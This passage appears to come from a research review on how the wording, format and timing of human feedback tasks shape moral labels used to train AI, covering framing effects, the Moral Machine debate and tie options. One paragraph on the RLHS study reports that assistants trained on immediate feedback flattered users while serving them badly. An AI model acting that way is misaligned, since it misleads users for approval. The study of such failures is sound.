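| Chance of the label "harmful" | First wording | Gentler wording, $d = 0.22$ | Gentler wording, $d = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
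| Close case, one rater | 50% | 41% | 31% |
| Close case, majority of five | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Clear case, one rater | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| Clear case, majority of five | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

With $d = 0.50$, the change of wording flips 19 in 100 individual labels in the close case, almost the same as Demaree-Cotton's 20 in 100, so about 80% of labels stay the same. But if a company took a majority vote, its verdict on the close case would depend heavily on the wording, and more so with more raters. With 101 raters, even the smaller effect would cut the chance of a "harmful" majority from 50% to about 4%. The majority label in the clear case hardly changes.

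The calculation probably overstates the risk in clear cases, since it assumes that wording affects them as much as other cases. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside morality in which framing effects shrank or vanished when people held strong attitudes or were judging something extreme. Most of the moral experiments use dilemmas, which meet neither condition. Counting flipped labels also misses changes in how strongly people object, which a slider would record.

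Both reviews contain less evidence about wording than their headline figures suggest. Of Demaree-Cotton's 30 significant effects, 26 come from changing which case people saw first. The other four come from replacing "you" with a named person. They average 28 points, although she doubts that they count. Her overall average of about 20 points leaves out 12 comparisons with no significant effect. Including their raw differences would lower it to 16.

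Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 (85%) come from the disease problem or a variant of it. Demaree-Cotton excluded the original problem because it asks people which program they would favor, and argued that choosing a policy is different from judging whether an act is right. McDonald and colleagues also say they excluded choices and preferences, which seems inconsistent with drawing most of their data from the disease problem. Effects from other scenarios where no lives were at risk averaged 0.43, but there were only 25 of them.

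The effects also vary far more than chance would allow. If the estimate of that variation is right, about 95% of true effects lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1, so some changes of wording probably do nothing and others have large effects. The published record also looks skewed, with few small studies reporting weak results and many studies just past the threshold for statistical significance. The corrected figure of 0.22 comes from a method that adds 93 hypothetical missing results to make the pattern symmetrical. Something other than missing studies could have caused the asymmetry, so 0.22 is a rough guess. It still seems a safer planning figure than 0.50 for a company that rewords a question without meaning to influence anyone.

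A further complication with "80% unchanged" is that the difference between two groups shows only the net movement. In the original disease problem, the share choosing the sure option differed by 50 points. That could mean that 50% of people would switch when the wording changed, all in the same direction, or that 72% would switch one way and 22% the other, 94% in all. That extreme is unlikely, but philosophers' and other people's opposite reactions to "Jim" show that some cancelling does happen. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments have to show both versions to the same people to find out how many switch, and they ran one that did. Even then, some people would change their answers without any change of wording, as they did in the kidney studies, so such an experiment also needs to repeat some questions word for word.

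### Wording in AI feedback tasks

Few experiments reword the question in an AI feedback task, even in 2025 and 2026. Ghafouri and colleagues reworded the prompts that people rated rather than the question about them. In their 15-person survey, the average score moved by 17.7 points across two pairs of prompts, but the reported figures are hard to reconcile. They imply a shift of about 26 points on one pair, which is barely possible if only the reported 13% or so of participants moved by 15 points or more.

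In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of a question and measured how this changed what an algorithm learned. Participants compared pairs of routes in a simple driving game, after learning that players lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would make people count only the points scored along the stretch shown. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", intended to make people compare each route with the best available play.

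Asking about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift toward counting points. Asking about decision-making produced a shift too small to distinguish from chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted a reward function to each group's choices, using the rule that the group's question encouraged. When the algorithm used the same rule, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people toward another.

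This is the most direct evidence that a single line of text can affect a learned reward, but it comes from only nine or ten people per question, and none of them made a moral judgment. The questions also arguably asked for different things, whereas questions using "forbid" and "not allow" ask for the same thing. Replacing human raters with AI judges may not avoid the problem. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of models' answers that chose one option from 4.3% to 68.8%.

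## Does it matter what raters are told to judge, and when they are asked?

Redesigning the screen can also change what raters are asked to judge. In the dementia case, a company could ask whether answer A recommends telling the father something false, or whether it breaks a rule against deceiving vulnerable people. Nearly every rater would agree that A recommends a falsehood, but fewer might agree that it breaks the rule, even if the rule covers any falsehood.

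### Stating facts and finding violations

A developer who wants to enforce a rule might ask raters only factual questions and let a computer work out the violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this produces the same verdicts as asking people directly whether the rule was broken. They wrote four codes, covering clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which made an item a violation. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

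The researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the factual version, workers saw no rule and said only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers recorded a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. In the rule version, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Twenty workers judged each item in each version.

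Workers found more violations in the factual version under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly between the two versions for 37.8% of the meals, and for up to 63% of the meals workers disagreed about in the factual version. For comments, the setting closest to judging a chatbot's answers, the share was only 3.5%. Up to 5% of items can show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that any particular comment got a different verdict is weak, but the average gap across all 2,000 comments is clear.

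Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether workers in the factual version had lacked context, since "high skin exposure" means something different at the office than at a party. They gave a third group the factual questions along with a sentence about the setting. This group's answers still differed from the rule verdicts, and for meals and dogs the added context made no significant difference. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" didn't significantly change the verdicts either, so the gap between factual answers and rule verdicts isn't the kind of framing effect that the disease problem produces.

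Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether something is a violation, because a wrong verdict could hurt someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world.

Accidental clicks may also explain part of the gap. Workers in the factual version had three chances to click yes by accident, and one accident was enough to record a violation. If 3% of all clicks on clearly innocent items were accidents, the factual version would flag about 9% of those items and the rule version 3%. That could explain much of the gap for clothing and comments, but not the larger gaps for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues could reply that workers in the rule version also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But those workers marked features as reasons for a verdict, so anyone who had found no violation had little reason to mark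 any.

The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the rule verdicts as the correct answers. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to call an innocent item a violation. The drop in accuracy was about as large as the drop from adding 20–40% random noise to the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. The test favors models trained on rule verdicts, since a model usually does best on the kind of label it learned from. Still, the results show that a company that collects factual labels to enforce a rule could get a model that is harsher than people who apply the rule themselves.

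Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train on factual labels for this purpose, but they can't prove it because few developers publish their labeling procedures. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished between asking raters for their own view of what is hateful and asking them to apply a platform's definition. Balagopalan and colleagues consider both tasks factual, because in neither do raters decide whether someone has broken a rule. By that reasoning, "Which answer is more harmful?" is also a factual question, and raters might be more lenient if asked whether the model should be corrected for its answer. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments, which covered skirts, lunches, dogs and forum comments.

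### Knowing that the answer will train an AI

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, says in *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, that people would label features differently "if they knew those features would be used for a judgment". Her claim goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested, because the people who read the rule also gave the verdict. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tested more directly whether people answer differently when they know how their answers will be used.

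Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. One group learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round.

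This group rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than a control group did, but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 about the same. In a second experiment, some participants trained an AI that only other people would face. They rejected unfair offers about as often as participants who expected to face the AI themselves, and more often than the control group, so self-interest doesn't seem to explain the change. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about $d = 0.36$ in the first experiment and between 0.6 and 0.7 in the second, at least as large as many of the framing effects on moral judgments.

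But rejecting an offer cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake. The control group also saw no webcam icon, and a picture of a camera could make people act more virtuously whether or not they care about training an AI.

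*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. According to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), each experiment had roughly 200–300 participants, and people kept up the changed behavior after the training ended. If that holds for labeling work, a company couldn't restore raters' ordinary behavior just by telling them that the next batch won't be used to train AI.

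The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the setting may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A follow-up by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), made the selfish strategy more attractive. This time the AI would respond to proposals in a later session, so people who trained it to accept low offers could profit both immediately and later. Participants still rejected unfair offers across three experiments. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. But someone who values fairness could also reject a low offer after careful thought, so the rejections alone don't show which kind of thinking people used.

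Paid raters presumably know that they are training an AI, so any such effect would already be present in most RLHF labels. It would matter most to a company that combines those labels with thumbs-up ratings from users, who may not be thinking about training. The effect would mislead a company that wants to predict how people behave, but a company that wants to know how an AI should behave may prefer answers from people who have that question in mind.

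### Choosing a principle without knowing who gains

Participants in the ultimatum game always knew they were the ones receiving the offer. The philosopher John Rawls proposed removing this kind of self-interest with a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, a set of five studies with 2,508 participants.

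Participants harvested trees in a group where some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. They chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could maximize the total harvest, mostly by helping members with dense fields, or it could give priority to the worst-off. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

People who didn't know their position chose to prioritize the worst-off more often. Their attitudes to risk and their politics didn't adequately explain this. They were more likely to mention fairness unprompted when they gave their reasons, and to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and had a selfish reason to switch.

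That stability favors the veil if unstable answers are a problem, but it doesn't show that the chosen principle is right. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximizing average welfare, which is closer to the principle that the veil made less popular. Weidinger and colleagues also studied only the choice of a principle and did not train a model on the results. Their method would suit a company writing guidelines better than one collecting thousands of comparisons, because a rater comparing two answers about someone else's father usually has no personal stake for the veil to hide.

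### Training raters to fit the algorithm

An RLHF algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn their values into choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who reworded the question in a driving game, also tried to make people follow the algorithm's rule by displaying a statistic or by training them. The usual assumption is that people compare the points scored along each path. An alternative is that they compare regret, meaning how far each path falls short of the best possible play. When moves have predictable results, the regret of a path is:

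$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{points scored} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V$ is the most points that a perfect player could still score from a given place. Suppose the destination is worth 50 points and is six moves from the start, and each move loses a point. Path X collects two one-point coins in three moves but ends three squares farther from the destination. Path Y collects nothing and ends three squares closer. X scores −1 and Y scores −3, so a rater who counts points should prefer X. But X has a regret of 4 and Y has a regret of 0, so a rater who judges the quality of the moves should prefer Y. Under the logistic formula that RLHF uses, the chance of choosing X is 88% if the rater judges by points and about 2% if the rater judges by regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the rater's choice.

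In the largest experiment, the screen showed people either the points or the regret of each path. The researchers never told them to use these numbers, but their choices moved significantly toward whichever statistic they saw. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the statistics and had them practice with feedback. They also tested whether the training carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth.

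The table compares these results with those for the reworded questions. In the version of the game with random tunnels, a sensible decision can end badly, so the researchers added a question to make people judge a path by its points plus the prospects from where it ended.

| Change to the task | Rule it encouraged | People per group | Did choices move toward the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
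|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display a statistic | Points | 39 (42 in control) | Yes | Yes |
| Display a statistic | Regret | 43 (42 in control) | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters | Points | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train raters | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch games | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch games | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
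| Change the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Points plus prospects | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The last column is weaker evidence than the one before it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the learned rewards' performance curves without a significance test. In the spaceship game, the learned reward improved after regret training even though people's choices had not detectably moved toward regret, so chance may explain some of these improvements. The training experiment also changed the question to suit each group, so its effect doesn't come from training alone. Displaying a statistic produced clear results in a larger sample, but it isn't practical outside an experiment, because a company that could calculate the true score of each answer wouldn't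 need raters.

The game had a fixed scoring system and no moral content, so the researchers could check each learned reward against that system. A company has no such system for the dementia case. If it trained its raters to consider only the father's comfort, their answers would probably become more consistent and easier to predict, but the company couldn't tell from the data whether the answers had also become worse.

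Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. That distinction makes sense when the values are a list of points that everyone has memorized. It is harder to maintain if raters construct their moral preferences while answering, because the training then helps determine what they prefer.

### Judging what hasn't happened yet

Raters may also be predicting how the model will behave. Someone who approves of the kind lie might still choose the honest answer because they worry that a less capable model would learn to lie in other situations. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about an AI's abilities affect people's choices. They told participants that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the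 simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair.

People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than people who had seen the competent driving. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The final analysis included 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

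Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' beliefs about the car. The written comments support this explanation, since people who had seen the crash described the car as less safe. But a video of a crash could also make people think harder about safety, whatever they believe about this particular car.

The researchers simulated both the labeler and the agent in a small grid with cliffs to test how a labeler's mistaken beliefs about an agent affect its training. An agent that never moved randomly earned an average of 7.9 points when the labeler knew this, and 3.5 when the labeler assumed it moved randomly half the time. When the agent did move randomly half the time, a labeler who knew this produced a better result than one who assumed it never did (−7.4 points against −8.5), because the mistaken labeler's choices taught the agent to walk too close to the cliffs. The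 correct belief gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement tested. The researchers suggest telling raters about a model's known limitations, or showing them its current behavior during training.

Raters also have to predict what will happen to the user. A customer may be pleased with a shopping assistant that glosses over a missing feature, then regret the purchase a week later. If the company collects feedback at the end of the conversation, it rewards the assistant for raising the customer's expectations. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing that outcome.

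Liang and colleagues compared hindsight feedback with immediate feedback in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training on immediate feedback produced assistants that pleased users while serving them badly, and training on hindsight feedback substantially reduced the problem. The advantage appeared with both PPO and DPO, and people who evaluated the assistants also favored the hindsight method. This is direct evidence that the timing of feedback can change a trained model, but the training feedback came from language models instead of people. The tasks also had fairly clear outcomes, such as whether the customer got the product they wanted.

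Hindsight is harder to rely on for moral judgments. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when it turned out badly, even though the doctor couldn't have known that it would. Feedback given after the outcome is known could therefore penalize a model for bad luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. Averaging over many simulated outcomes would reduce the role of luck if the simulations are realistic.

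Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the model being trained simulates the outcomes itself. In the dementia case, though, the label could depend on which outcome the model simulates. Raters will probably approve of the lie if they see the father relax and go to bed, but probably not if they see him wait by the door until midnight.

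## What happens when the screen leaves out an answer people want to give?

A rater who thinks both dementia answers have merit cannot say so on a scale with no midpoint. Such a scale uses forced choice, meaning that people must pick one of the listed options and cannot abstain or treat them alike. The best-known argument about how forced choice affects moral judgments concerns the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should kill.

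### Forty million crashes

The Moral Machine site opened in June 2016 as a "serious game". Each screen showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. Staying on course would kill one group of up to five characters, and swerving would kill another. Visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

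A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 focused on the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status, with two dilemmas for each. An age dilemma, for example, set young characters against elderly ones. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varied three other dimensions, for a total of nine: which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

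The random variation allowed the researchers to use conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of a package affects people's choices. Across the age dilemmas, the young group was crossing illegally about as often as the elderly group, and was in the car's path about as often. These differences cancel out on average, which leaves the effect of age:

$$\text{effect of age} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly})$$

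The effect for sparing the young over the old was 0.49, which is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of being spared. One of the two groups always dies, so these probabilities add up to 1, and people must have spared the young about 75% of the time. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the other effects: 0.58 for humans over pets, 0.51 for more lives over fewer, 0.35 each for law-abiding pedestrians and people of higher status, 0.16 for the fit, 0.12 for women, 0.10 for pedestrians over passengers and 0.06 for staying on course. An effect of 0.12 means that people spared the women in about 56% of the gender dilemmas.

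Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences they found (sparing humans, more lives, and the young) as building blocks for discussions of a universal machine ethics. They noted that the third conflicts with a German ethics commission's rules, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. They warned of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children, though they did not say that governments must follow public opinion.

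### A button for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people's apparent preference for inequality came from the question format. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how companies should program self-driving cars, with one question per dimension. A random half had to choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% of them chose to save the women. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% chose that option.

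Bigman and Gray say that their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's. Both sets of results favor women, but Bigman and Gray's figure of 87.7% is far above the Moral Machine's 56%. This is probably because they asked about gender alone, so even a slight preference for women could decide the answer. In the Moral Machine, respondents also had to consider jaywalking and swerving.

The second study, with 843 Americans, reworded the third option so that the car would still decide whom to save and whom to kill, but without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was whether people obeyed the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

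In the third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on personal features (age, gender and status). Of these people, 89.9% chose the first car. But this was also a forced choice, and someone who wanted a car to spare children but ignore wealth had no matching option. The result therefore can't show that people reject each personal feature separately.

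Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want cars to discriminate by race.

### The sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that the way researchers measure these preferences can affect the results. But they objected that Bigman and Gray's first two options mentioned killing while "treat equally" did not. They argued that the third option could just as accurately have been for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They pointed out that even the milder rewording in the second study reduced the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Differences between the samples could explain some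 of that drop, since the two studies recruited people from different online panels and the first included Britain.

They also argued that Moral Machine users could have ignored age. Every dilemma varied at least two dimensions, so a user could, for example, have kept the car on course every time, regardless of who was in the way. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared.

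In Bigman and Gray's first study, 22.2% of participants wanted to save the young, 0.5% wanted to save the elderly and 77.3% wanted equal treatment. If everyone in the last group had ignored age while playing the Moral Machine, the effect of age could have been at most about 0.22. The second study's answers would allow about 0.39. The Moral Machine found 0.49, higher than either limit. This may be because its users were a different, self-selected group, or because many people who want equal treatment fall back on age when a screen makes them choose.

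The reply's main evidence was unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one per dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint gave both equal weight. Of the users who saw the page, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one slider. Their final settings still clearly favored humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. For gender, fitness, passengers and swerving, where users had shown only weak preferences in the dilemmas, the most common setting was equality. The results clearly differed only for social status, where users had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal.

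The sliders are a weaker test of equality than the number of users suggests, because the software started each one at a rough estimate of the user's own preference rather than in the middle. It based the estimate on the choices the user had just made. Only 190,862 users moved the slider that people adjusted least, and about two-thirds left it alone. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at users who had moved each slider, but those users had also started from the software's estimates. Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may not have wanted to contradict 13 decisions they had just made.

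The two papers also describe the sliders differently. The 2018 paper says they let users report how important each dimension had been *in their decisions*. The reply says they show how important each dimension *should* be. A user who read the page the first way, and had mostly saved children, would correctly leave the age slider near the baby, whatever they thought a car should do.

The results for status are the best evidence in favor of the sliders. The Moral Machine found equally large effects for status and obeying the law (0.35), yet users moved the status slider to equality and left the law slider where it was. If they had only been trying to look consistent, they should have left both alone.

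### What does "equally" mean?

Both the sliders and the third option let people choose equality, but the results still differed on age. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age, while most slider users favored the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that the methods may be measuring one stable set of preferences in different ways, or drawing out different parts of preferences that people haven't settled yet.

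A third explanation is that people didn't know what they were choosing. A car that treats a man and a woman equally still has to hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. The car also needs a rule for what to do, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the groups from one accident to the next. If a woman is in its path, staying on course kills her, while a random choice gives her an even chance.

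The three researchers, including Bigman from the original critique, asked 102 people to choose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. A third option always named one of the three rules. People chose it 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. In the age dilemma, only 41% of answers were impartial, and the rest saved the child.

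| Format | Age | Gender | Number of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 75% spared the young | 56% spared women | 76% spared more lives |
| One question, two options | 96.1% save the young | 87.7% save women | 99.6% save more lives |
| "Treat equally" added | 77.3% equal | 97.9% equal | 39.7% equal |
| Third option reworded | 61.1% equal | 92.6% equal | 17.9% equal |
| Moral Machine sliders | Skewed toward the young | Equality most common | Skewed toward more lives |
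| Third option names a rule | 41.2% impartial | 89.5% impartial | Not asked |

The 39.7% who chose equality over saving more lives were probably confused in the same way. Tossing a coin between one person and three would kill the larger group half the time, and almost nobody says they want that. Some of these people may have meant that every life counts the same, which is a reason to save three rather than one.

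### What would a car learn from each set of answers?

Before the 2018 paper appeared, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues had turned Moral Machine data into a working decision system, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). From 18.3 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people, they estimated how much weight each person gave to each of 23 features, then averaged the weights across people into a single list, $\bar\beta$. The system picks the outcome whose features $x$ give the highest value of $\bar\beta^{\top}x$.

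This rule picks a side unless two scores are exactly equal. If the average weights favor women even slightly, the system will save the women every time the two groups are otherwise alike, so a 56–44 split among people would become 100–0 in the car's decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should decide who lives. They intended the system only for cases that engineering and the law leave open.

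Bigman and Gray didn't train a system on the answers they collected, but a car that followed the majority would ignore both gender and age, and would need an extra rule to decide whom to hit. A car that followed the majority in the 2025 study would ignore gender but save the child. In every format that covered the number of lives, the answers favored saving more. The missing button therefore changes the result a great deal for gender and hardly at all for numbers. For age, the result also depends on how the button is worded.

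Researchers still use the forced choices. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers from each of 137 countries and uses each country's model to decide simulated dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well language models match people by their distance from the Moral Machine's nine effects. A model that gave no weight to age, gender, fitness or status, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants asked, and matched people perfectly on the other effects would be about 0.63 away from the human result, so it would look misaligned.

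### "Tie", "both bad" and "don't know"

Few human preference datasets let raters say they are indifferent, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because a tie seems to contain no useful information. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, had seven options, including one for when neither response is valid but none for when both are equally good. Among newer projects, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes "about the same", and a quality check in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered both "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge".

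A missing tie button can reverse a result. Suppose 100 raters see the dementia case. Thirty firmly believe the lie is wrong and choose B. The other 70 think both answers have a point. If the screen makes them choose, 60 click A and ten click B, so A wins by 60 to 40. If they can click a tie button instead, B wins by 30 to 0. Miller and Ziegler (2024), in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, show in theory that an option to abstain can likewise change both the size and the direction of a feature's effect in surveys about candidates or news stories.

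McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people to make 15 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants were randomly split into two groups: 60 people had to pick a patient each time, and 62 could also choose to "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

A company that receives such answers could drop the coin flips, or count each one as half a vote for either patient. Neither method recovers what the forced group chose:

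| Treatment of indecision | Share for the more popular patient | Bradley–Terry score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83.4% | 1.62 |
| Coin flip allowed, flips dropped | 88.7% | 2.06 |
| Coin flip allowed, flips split evenly | 77.3% | 1.22 |

For the results to match the forced group's, about 71% of the coin flips would have had to go to the more popular patient. Many people who ask for a coin flip therefore seem to have a preference they don't want to act on. McElfresh and colleagues found both mismatches statistically significant, but their test overstates the certainty because it treated 15 answers from one person as if they came from 15 people.

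One proposed repair is to let raters mark ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model trained without a tie option will misjudge how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Its analysis assumes that raters who see a tie click at random when the screen makes them choose, but the kidney data suggest that they don't. A tie button also achieves little if developers discard the ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) did so and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, though its ties came from a fixed rule rather than human raters.

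People also decline to choose for different reasons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) separates indifference (the options are equally good) from incomparability (each is better in a way that the person can't trade off) and from abstaining out of uncertainty. A rater who can't weigh mercy against honesty is not saying that the two dementia answers deserve the same score. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment methods "flawed from the start" because raters can't report that they find two options incomparable. It adds that a perfectly rational person may look irrational when a screen makes them rank things they can't compare.

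Each choice should also affect training differently. A tie should pull the two answers' scores together, and "don't know" should leave them unchanged. "Both bad" should lower both scores, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them, so it can't record this. If one button combines "both bad" with "cannot judge", it is impossible to tell whether the answers were bad or the rater couldn't judge them.

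These buttons may let people avoid the effort of answering. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that "no opinion" options in surveys mostly attracted people who were putting in little effort, and that offering them did not make the remaining answers more consistent. Such people might have given a usable answer if pressed. But the paper that distinguishes the three reasons cites a 2022 experiment in which people who could defer made more consistent choices, perhaps partly because they deferred the hard cases. A tie button doesn't guarantee stable answers either. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments three days later, they preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on the pairs where people had called one response "much better".

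Sometimes people want a better answer than either of the two on the screen. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added a compromise and a way of reframing the problem to 307 two-option moral dilemmas. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time. Random clicking would have produced 50%, since two of the four options were new, but the compromise alone got more than a third of the choices. The values behind people's choices also shifted, away from truthfulness and justice and toward wisdom. The task explicitly emphasized resolving conflict, which may have favored the compromises.

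There is less evidence about how leaving out an answer affects trained models. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models can favor one response about as decisively when raters disagree as when they agree, so a model trained on those scores would learn to favor one response even when people are divided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) let language models choose a coin flip when deciding which patient should receive a kidney, and found that they rarely did, although people often did. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but the pattern still differed from people's.

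Expressing more indecision doesn't always bring a model closer to human judgment. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), participants could give a kidney to a patient who had never engaged in harmful behavior, give it to one who had, or leave the choice to chance. About 68% of people chose the first patient. Reasoning models chose that patient only 9.4% of the time and described allocating kidneys by past behavior as unjust.

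## Do ratings and comparisons give the same moral ordering?

A company could show raters the two dementia answers one at a time and ask them to rate each from 1 to 7, or show both together and ask which is better. The two methods may put the answers in different orders, though they should agree if raters simply report how good they think each answer is. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about preference reversals, in which a person chooses A over B but puts a higher value on B.

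### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet they would rather play in each of 12 pairs. About an hour later, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

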